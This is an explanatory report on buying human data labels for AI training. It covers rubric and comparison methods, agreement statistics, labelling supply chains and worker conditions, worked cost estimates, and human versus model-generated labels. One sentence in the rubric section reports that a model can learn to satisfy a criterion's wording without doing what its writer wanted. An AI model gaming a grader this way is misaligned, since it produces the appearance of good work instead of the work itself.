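# Human data labelling for AI: cost, rubrics, choice of labellers and worker welfare

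## What human labellers produce for AI systems and how the work is organised

Human data labelling is paid work in which people produce, compare or grade the examples that developers use to train and test AI systems. A labeller may be a crowdworker in Cairo who tags photographs for a few cents each, or a tax lawyer who lists what a sound answer to a client's question must contain. Researchers and companies also call labellers annotators or data workers.

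A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This stage gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but does not make it reliably follow instructions or give accurate answers. Developers work on those qualities in a second stage, called post-training. Most labelling for language models is used in post-training or in the tests that come after it.

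### The kinds of labelling task

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter to a landlord who has kept a £900 deposit. Labellers can produce six kinds of data from that request.

Labellers can write the letter themselves, which gives the model a *demonstration* to imitate. Or they can make a *preference comparison* by reading two letters from a model and marking the better one. For example, they might prefer a letter that names the sum and sets a date for repayment to one that digresses into the history of tenants' rights. Choosing a letter usually takes less effort than writing one, but the choice doesn't record why the labeller preferred it.

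A *rubric* puts the reasons for a judgement in writing, as a list of weighted criteria that an answer either meets or fails. For the tenant's letter, the rubric might give 8 points for stating the sum, 6 for setting a date and 4 for asking the landlord to itemise any deductions, and subtract 6 for threatening the landlord with prison. A *rubric grade* records whether a letter meets each criterion. An *ideal answer*, or "golden" answer in industry slang, earns every positive point and no penalties. It has the same form as a demonstration, and a developer may train on it as one, but it also lets a reviewer check that the rubric can be satisfied.

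Labellers also write *prompts meant to make the model fail*. A developer learns little from requests that its model already handles, so some buyers accept only prompts that the current model fails on. For example, a labeller might take a tenant's request for help writing about a deposit, add that a former flatmate paid it and has since moved abroad, and keep the new version if the model still writes as though the tenant had paid. Such prompts take longer to find as the model improves.

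One person often makes several of these products for a single task. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning built by the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote prompts based on their own work and then wrote a rubric for the model's final answer. About three in ten prompts followed a conversation of several turns with a model. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. The test has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric criteria, or roughly 18 per task.

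### How comparisons become a training signal

The standard procedure for training on comparisons comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022 by retraining GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how much people would like it. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained on demonstrations.

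The link between a person's choice and the reward model's number is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. In this example the error is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

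OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Buyers of comparisons have reason to ask whether a seller is counting rankings or pairs, because 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts.

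Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. But the model had learned the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. To test how widely those preferences were shared, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that one labeller can stand in for another within a team. It is much weaker evidence about the wider public, because OpenAI had picked the whole team with the same screening test.

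### How rubrics become a score

A rubric needs no reward model of this kind. The usual score is

score = points earned / positive points available

The tenant's rubric offers 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 positive points. A letter that states the sum and sets a date but omits the itemised deductions earns 8 + 6 = 14 points, for a score of 14/18, or 0.78. If it also threatens prison, it loses 6 points and scores 8/18, or 0.44. Penalties count only in the numerator, so a letter that did nothing but threaten prison would score below zero.

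Akyürek and colleagues took this formula from HealthBench, an earlier test built on medical conversations, and added a variant that scores the worst possible answer 0 and the best 1. Under the variant, the same letter scores (8 + 6)/(18 + 6), or 0.58. Both scores are valid, so a reader comparing rubric scores from two projects has to know which formula each used.

To train a model on a rubric, a developer has a model judge (a language model that grades in a person's place) check each new answer against every criterion. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the weighted sum of the verdicts then serves as the reward. The labeller is therefore paid to write a rubric that can be used to grade any number of future answers, rather than to compare two finished ones. Careless wording also does more harm in a rubric because, as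 Shan and Shao warn, a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing what its writer wanted.

### Measuring whether labellers agree

If two competent people give opposite labels to the same item, a model cannot learn much from either label. The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of items that both people label the same way. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

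Percent agreement flatters easy or lopsided tasks. In the invented table below, two labellers grade the same 100 answers on one criterion.

| | Labeller B: met | Labeller B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Labeller A: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so percent agreement is 80%. But each of them says "met" 80% of the time. Two people who ticked boxes at random with that habit would both say "met" on 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not met" on another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and so would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

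kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each labeller had said "met" half of the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Experts' agreement on hard material falls well short of a kappa of 1. When pairs of professionals graded the same model answers on 101 PRBench tasks, their average kappa was 0.589. The InstructGPT figure converts to about 0.45, assuming that two labellers choosing blindly would agree half of the time. The two numbers come from different tasks, so they do not show that rubrics are more reliable, but they give a buyer some idea of how much agreement to expect. A vendor who promises near-perfect agreement on open-ended questions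 is either reporting percentage agreement instead of kappa or using easy questions.

### The supply chain

Labels usually reach a developer through several hands:

AI developer → vendor → platform or outsourcing firm → labeller

The vendor sells finished data and is responsible for its quality. Below the vendor, the work is organised through crowdsourcing platforms or outsourcing firms, which *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by how they manage workers. On a platform, software assigns and supervises the tasks, while an outsourcing firm puts workers under human managers, much as a call centre does. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers outside rich countries use global platforms such as Appen, Clickworker and Microworkers, where they count as independent "work providers". Companies, call centres and start-ups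 recruit others. Pidoux and colleagues found 17 major outsourcing firms active in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. They mapped these firms partly from what former workers in a content moderators' union knew of the industry, so the map is good evidence of where the firms operate but doesn't show how many people work for them.

Each link sees only part of the chain. The pattern below is typical, though contracts vary.

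| Link | Usually knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | What its model does badly, what it pays the vendor, the finished data | Who did the work, for what pay and in what conditions |
| Vendor | The client, the price it charges and the price it pays | What the data will do to the model, or when the client will stop ordering |
| Platform or outsourcing firm | The labellers' identities, hours and earnings | The developer's plans, and sometimes the developer's name |
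| Labeller | The instructions and the pay for the task | The client, the purpose, and how many others are on the project |

Much of this ignorance is deliberate, because developers do not want rivals to learn what they are training their models to do. Projects run under code names, and labellers sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements also keep workers from discussing their work with each other or describing their experience to the next employer. Pidoux and colleagues report that such agreements had isolated the moderators in the union before they began to speak in public.

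The chain can also be short. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI, trained them for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Mercor, a San Francisco company that now supplies many leading laboratories, is both a vendor and a platform. It interviews applicants with an AI system, contracts with them directly and charges the client a marked-up hourly rate, according to investment researchers at Contrary Research.

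### From image tags to professional judgement

Paid labelling on the internet began with small jobs that almost anyone could do. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such jobs, in 2005, and computer scientists soon used it to pay strangers to name the objects in photographs. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used in the major advance in image recognition in 2012, was built this way. Requesters posted tasks and workers completed them, with no further obligation on either side.

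Buyers moved away from that open marketplace as they sought more control over quality. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of suppliers in Europe, Africa and Latin America, describes a shift towards specialised platforms that run whole projects for clients. It concludes that AI data work now follows the same pattern of outsourcing and offshoring as other global industries.

InstructGPT's contractors wrote and ranked answers instead of naming things in pictures, as earlier labellers had. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the method famous. Its weakness became apparent as models improved, because readers without training in law or medicine tend to reward answers in those fields that sound right, whether or not they are. The problem was smaller in programming, where a computer can run the code to check whether it works. Few other professions have a test like that, so rubrics written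 by practitioners became the substitute.

Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reported that by late 2025 Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers to train models, and OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers and Juilliard music students. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. OpenAI and Google then stopped buying from Scale because they did not want to share their plans with a company part-owned by a competitor. Mercor, its rival Surge AI and other suppliers quickly moved in to replace it, according to Contrary Research.

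The newest product is the simulated workplace, a set of imitation business applications in which an AI agent can practise a job from start to finish. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds them. Some researchers expect these environments to replace some human feedback, although people still have to decide what counts as good work in them.

### The size of the workforce and the market

No public body counts the people who do this work, and most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and said its network had more than five million paid experts.

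Mercor's revenue suggests that most of its five million registered experts do not work regularly. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that The Information saw in July and that 茄子 (2026) describes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of the total to its contractors, or some $409 million, which is about $82 for each of five million people over six months. At the average pay of $85 an hour that Contrary Research gives for October 2025, the same money would employ about 4,600 people full time. Average pay may have changed since then, but at no plausible rate could this money employ five million people regularly. Contrary Research put the number of active contractors in October 2025 at just over 30,000.

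In a broader estimate commissioned by Scale AI, the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that the industry provides earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people and a further 9,000 full-time jobs (Combs, *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*, December 2025). An "earning opportunity" can be a few hours of work, so this figure too is a better measure of how many people do some of this work than of how many make a living from it.

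Forecasts of market size conflict. The Oxford Economics study forecasts that the United States market alone will reach $19 billion by 2030, while Contrary Research cites a projection of $17.1 billion for the data-labelling industry in the same year, up from $3.8 billion in 2024. Actual sales are a firmer guide. Contrary Research puts 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion for Surge AI and about $870 million for Scale AI, which together would be more than half of that $3.8 billion. Mercor told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $2 billion by June 2026, though it was hardly in the business in 2024.

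## Estimating the cost and time of human preference data

A vendor's revenue is no guide to the price of one project. To estimate that price, a buyer first works out the cost of the labelling itself:

labelling cost = comparisons × labels per comparison × hours per label × hourly rate

The buyer then adds the work around it, and finally the vendor's margin, which is a share of the price:

price = (labelling cost + replacing discarded labels + training + review) / (1 − margin)

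### Filling in the formula

The number of comparisons worth buying depends partly on what else the money could buy. For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained language models with fewer than ten billion parameters more than 1,000 times, on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples split in various proportions between demonstrations and comparisons. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of comparisons worked better, and a good split could make up for a much smaller budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. The exact proportions may not hold for larger models, but a buyer who can afford only a few hundred examples probably should not buy comparisons.

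Most developers pay for one label per comparison. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is unusual in having four. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained models on one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate normal practice, but tested them against the majority vote.

A little arithmetic supports that division. Suppose each labeller picks the better answer 80% of the time and labellers make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

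0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Tripling the cost therefore raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%. The true gain is smaller, because real labellers make some of the same mistakes. For training data, spending the same money on three times as many different comparisons may help more, because scattered errors partly cancel out. The extra labels are worth more in a test set, where each wrong label lowers a good model's score.

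A buyer who wants a majority of three can get it for less by ordering two labels first and a third only when the two differ. These labellers would differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of comparisons. The average falls from 3 labels per comparison to 2.32, and the majority verdicts stay the same.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured time per label. Labellers read a difficult question about a document and two long answers, then chose the better answer. A plain comparison of this kind took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. The researchers dropped unusually long timings to exclude breaks, so a buyer who pays by the hour should allow somewhat more time.

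### A worked example

At 419 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 1,164 hours and cost $23,300 at $20 an hour. Three independent labels on each comparison take about 3,490 hours and cost $69,800. Ordering the third label only when the first two disagree would reduce the cost to roughly $54,000.

The overheads below are invented but plausible. The project has 25 labellers, who each get six hours of paid training. It discards a tenth of all labels and replaces them. A reviewer on $30 an hour redoes a tenth of the labels as a check, and the vendor keeps 33% of the price.

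| | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labels | $23,278 | $69,833 |
| Replacing discarded labels | $2,586 | $7,759 |
| Training | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Review | $3,880 | $11,639 |
| **All labour** | **$32,744** | **$92,231** |
| Vendor's margin | $16,127 | $45,428 |
| **Price to the buyer** | **$48,871** | **$137,659** |
| Price per comparison | $4.89 | $13.77 |

Two lines in this table are easy to get wrong. A project that throws away a tenth of its labels needs to collect 11,111 (10,000 / 0.9), not 11,000, to end up with 10,000. A margin of 33% adds 49% to the cost of labour, because the margin is a percentage of the final price.

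According to 茄子, the 33% is Mercor's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27% in 2025, and the company expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, the same $32,744 of labour would cost the buyer $74,400.

Usable labels account for less than half of the single-label price, and spending on a small real project was split in a similar way. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives the cost of labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour through Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. The researchers spent £18 on a test, £54 on a pilot, £162 on the main work and £77.92 on the platform's fee, so the main work made up 52% of the total.

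### Why published prices differ so much

Published costs for one human comparison run from ten cents to more than a dollar, and the worked example is higher still.

The lowest estimates come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of reward models built at the Chinese company Skywork AI. Fewer than 20 trained labellers spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a price of $0.67 that an earlier research team paid Google Cloud's labelling service. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides the labour cost of an older data collection by the number of samples in it, and estimates that a buyer would plausibly pay $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for similar data now.

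| Source | Cost per comparison | Time per comparison | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Labelling of ready-made pairs, partly by unpaid researchers |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.67 | Not given | The price of a commercial service |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30–1.55 | Not given | Labour only, estimated from another project |
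| CH-Wang and colleagues | $2.33 if paid at $20 an hour | 419 seconds | Labour only, on long answers |
| Worked example, one label | $4.89 | 419 seconds | Labour, overheads and margin |

Most of the spread in cost comes from how long each comparison takes. At $20 an hour, a 10-second comparison costs under 6 cents and a 419-second one costs $2.33, more than forty times as much. Skywork's labellers could work quickly partly because they judged pairs from public datasets, so nobody had to write prompts or generate answers. Language models also checked many of the factual questions in advance, and the team gave priority to pairs with a clear right answer and dropped those that a labeller could not decide.

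Pay and accounting explain much of the rest of the difference. If Skywork's most expensive pairs also took the longest, $0.70 for five minutes is $8.40 an hour. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. A company that has to recruit and pay people for fresh comparisons of long answers will probably spend more than $0.70 a pair. Liu and colleagues' own planning example assumes $0.50 a pair, so $50,000 buys 100,000 comparisons, while nearly the same sum buys 10,000 in the worked example.

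None of these figures shows what leading AI developers pay for the labels behind their commercial models. Raghavendra and colleagues note that these developers rarely disclose the price. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much-repeated figure of around $8 million for Meta's spending on Llama 2 preference data, but this is an outside estimate and so weak evidence of what Meta paid.

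Most prices published since 2025 are for work other than preference comparisons. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports what recruiters were offering attorneys in October 2026. Industry insiders quoted in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) say model developers in China pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. Those records can contain many steps, so their prices can't be used to estimate the cost of a single choice between two answers.

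### Getting more from each reading

Labellers in CH-Wang and colleagues' study probably spent most of the seven minutes reading and thinking, since asking them for more feedback added little time. In the fuller protocol, they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds, 36 more than a plain comparison. At $20 an hour, the extra feedback costs 20 cents a comparison, or $2,000 for the project of 10,000.

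A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one. Each rewrite formed a new training pair with the version just before it, in which the newer version counted as the better answer. Labellers disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so one session with two answers could yield

1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs

That is 44 seconds of human time per pair, against 419 for an ordinary comparison. But CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. They used 263 human judgements to rate the trained models by Elo, a score computed from head-to-head contests. The model trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465, and the one trained on all 1,303 rewritten pairs scored 1634. A model trained on a sample of 277 rewritten pairs, the same number as the other methods had, scored 1620. Nearly all the gain therefore came from using rewritten pairs rather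 than from having more pairs.

The study tested answers to only 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for how far ordinary comparisons fell behind is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Nobody checked that every rewrite was an improvement. Still, highlighting adds 9% to labelling time, so it looks worth trying in a pilot.

### Why a project takes longer than its labelling

The labelling in the single-label example, including replacements, takes about 1,290 hours. If the 25 labellers work 20 hours a week each, they finish in under three weeks. The project itself might well take ten:

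- two weeks to recruit and screen labellers
- one week to train them and run a pilot
- one week to rewrite the instructions where the pilot exposed confusion
- three weeks of labelling, in three batches
- two weeks of pauses, one after each of the first two batches, while the developer tests the data
- one week of final review and replacements

Skywork's project took about nine months. Its team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, which would total about 80,000 to 120,000. Even if every label had taken the full five minutes, 3,000 labels would have taken 250 hours a week, or full-time work for about six people. The labelling went through eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model, looked for the pairs it misjudged and used them to choose what to label next, so further labelling had to wait for the training.

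A bigger team can finish sooner. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which more than 50 labellers ranked answers to 30,000 questions about images and videos within two months. Eight specialists checked their work at intervals and sent poor samples back to be redone. But a bigger team also needs more training and supervision, and a mistake in the instructions spoils more work before anyone notices it.

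Developers buy preference data in batches because they cannot tell by inspecting it whether it will help. They train on one batch, measure the result and then adjust the instructions or prompts. They may also need to replace the answers being compared, since they usually want answers from their current model, which changes with each round of training. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers now calculate how much each purchase improves a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data proved to be poor.

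Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written by a researcher who had bought such data for the AI company Hugging Face, shows how the cycle can fail. The vendor delivered comparisons weekly for six weeks. Hugging Face planned to use the first weeks to calibrate the task and hoped to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth. It saw no meaningful gain because its team was not ready to use the data. The deliveries continued, and in the last weeks the labellers were comparing answers from models the team had little confidence in.

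Hugging Face could not easily have asked the vendor to wait, because vendors schedule their labellers in advance. Interconnects reports that buyers must book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A developer should therefore have its training code and tests working before the first batch arrives, and negotiate the right to stop between batches.

Labellers may get no warning before a project pauses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, which took hours per task. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was cancelled. Katya had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a new flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45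 minutes after she signed the contract.

In the worked example, the buyer has little financial reason to keep paying labellers through a pause. Paying all 25 labellers for their usual 20 hours during a one-week pause would cost $10,000, while training 25 replacements would cost $3,000. This comparison leaves out the loss of the old team's experience and the risk that new labellers will apply the instructions differently, making later batches inconsistent with earlier ones.

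### What raises the cost, and which savings do harm

Long material is expensive to label because people have to read it before they can judge it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Making three comparisons after one reading cut the expected time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3, and the actual time was 1.8. This is a sound saving if the buyer allows for overlap. Three judgements about one passage partly repeat each other, as the pairs from a single ranking do, so they are worth less than judgements about three different passages.

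Expertise has a much larger effect on cost. At $400 an hour, a lawyer who took the same 419 seconds would cost about $47 per comparison, and 10,000 comparisons would come to $466,000 before overheads. Buyers can limit this cost by giving experts only the questions that need them. For example, they can send questions about contract law to lawyers and questions about the tone of an email to anyone who writes well.

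Prices by language are hard to find. *Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes the shortage of public preference data to high cost, and reports that multilingual preference data is even scarcer. Recruitment is likely to be slower and rates higher for languages with few qualified labellers, and the instructions need to be translated and tested again.

Hard questions also cost more than their reading time suggests. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, labellers' agreement on plain comparisons reached a kappa of only 0.47, so a buyer would need several labels per pair to get a dependable verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' project, a long question about an image took over 8 minutes on average. Labellers had to write a correct answer when all the answers were equally bad, and put a deliberate error into one when all were equally good.

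A tempting way to cut these costs is to show labellers the two answers and nothing else. Liu and colleagues tested what that does to the data. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 on standard tests and had the same labellers work on similar sets of pairs under three conditions:

| What the labellers had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
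| The above, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, the three sets of pairs had produced scores that differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare comparisons is smaller than that difference, so it may not be a real gain. The full protocol's 3.2-point gain is much larger. A buyer who removes the time and tools for checking facts may lose most of the value of the labelling while still paying for most of the work.

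Buying fewer comparisons is a safer way to save money. In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data hardly improved the reward model, while training on about 290,000 pairs that people and models had checked was enough for it to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

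## Deciding which labels to buy from people and which to generate with a model

A language model can choose between two answers for about a cent. On present evidence, model labels are the better first purchase for training on ordinary requests, but people are still needed for specialist subjects, test sets and questions about what users want.

### How AI feedback began

Anthropic introduced the idea of generating labels with a model in 2022, with Constitutional AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that a short list of written principles replaced human labels for harmful answers. The model criticised and revised its own answers against the list, and Anthropic then trained the reward model on AI-generated comparisons. A year later, Google researchers had an off-the-shelf model label pairs of answers directly, and reported results on a par with human labels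 for summaries and dialogue.

Model labels resemble human ones on everyday requests. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data, reports both human and model labels for 300 comparisons. People agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and with the models about 80% to 90% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which may mean they were accurate or made the same mistakes.

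### What a fixed budget buys

Google's researchers compared equal numbers of human and model labels, which ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, published in November 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech instead spent the same amount on each kind of label. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

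To make the synthetic helpfulness data, a small model wrote a conversation in the role of a random persona and gave two answers to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged the two answers 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the majority choice became the label. Each example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. Nearly all of that was for judging, which cost $1,053 in total for the helpfulness data, compared with about $16 for writing the conversations.

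| Budget | Human examples at $1.30 | Synthetic helpfulness examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Each trained model then answered 2,048 test prompts. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with a reference answer. A trained model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

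Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off, but human data never did better for the same money. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. It never caught up on summaries, where Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

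"Equal cost" here means budgets of $1,000 or less, which buy at most 769 human examples. Raghavendra and colleagues had already found that comparisons are poor value below about 1,000 examples. More synthetic data would not have helped a buyer with $13,000 much, and might have done harm. When the synthetic budget reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. At $13,000, human data would probably have given the better helpfulness model in two cases out of three.

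### How well the result stands up

The human price of $1.30 comes from a different kind of work. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report paying crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations in which the workers tried to make a chatbot say something harmful.

The best human data probably cost more than $1.30 a pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. At that price, each person would have earned 26 to 43 cents per pair.

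The Georgia Tech team redrew its results for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human-labelled example, and the conclusions held. The range is narrow, but a higher price would only strengthen the case for synthetic data. The helpfulness result at $1,000 would reverse only if the price fell to about 10 cents, because $1,000 would then buy the 10,000 examples that overtook synthetic data on two models. Ten cents is the bottom of Skywork's range, for quick judgements of ready-made pairs.

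The use of a model as evaluator is a more serious weakness. One model labelled the synthetic data and another marked the test, so any taste they share would favour synthetic data. To check the evaluator, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Agreement | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two researchers | 80% | 60% |
| Evaluator with the first researcher | 72% | 78% |
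| Evaluator with the second researcher | 76% | 66% |

With only 50 comparisons, each figure could be wrong by more than ten points in either direction. An agreement rate also does not show whether the evaluator's mistakes favour one kind of training. A second model judge agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries, but it belongs to the same Qwen family as the model that labelled the synthetic data.

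On helpfulness, the study's models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3. This answers one common objection to model judges, that they reward long answers.

The summary result is harder to trust. The evaluator's instructions closely follow those used to label the synthetic summaries, and they add a strong penalty for padding. Models trained on human data wrote summaries more than twice as long, so these instructions may partly explain why they lost.

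The researchers acknowledge that the small size of the models also limits the result. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic conversations, and a stronger one might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. The experiment can't show what would happen with a leading developer's model.

Human data was not always good either. One of the human datasets infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and all three models were worse after training on it than with no training.

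### Labelling hate speech

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026) avoids the problem of using a model as the evaluator by testing against human labels. Researchers in Munich and Copenhagen trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for $4.10 and a pool of nearly 26,000 comments for $28.

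The table gives each classifier's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and hostile comments as a group count as much as all other comments.

| Classifier | People, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 24,774 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
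| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, three of the four classifiers did about as well with human labels as with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's advantage therefore came mostly from providing more labels, and the extra labels did not help german-bert.

The result also depended on careful instructions. In an early pilot with one broad question, people hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.175). The researchers then asked two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2 received the same two questions. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower when it was given only the broad question.

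Overall scores did not reveal some of the model's errors. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Classifiers trained on its labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

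The researchers could measure all this only because several people had labelled each of the 1,200 comments set aside for evaluation. They concluded that people remain essential for labelling evaluation data. An expert who relabelled 120 of those comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the majority 88% of the time.

### Combining the two sources

Simply pooling human and synthetic examples seems to work badly. The Georgia Tech team spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources alone.

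Skywork had more success by using human labels to guide model labellers. Liu and colleagues' reward model improved by 0.1 points when language models alone decided which preference pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled, before asking them to judge a new pair, added 0.9 points over unguided model labels. The guided models then checked millions more pairs without further human work. Newer models may need less guidance, but a small set of careful human labels is probably more useful as examples for a model labeller than as a small part of the training data.

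### What developers still buy from people

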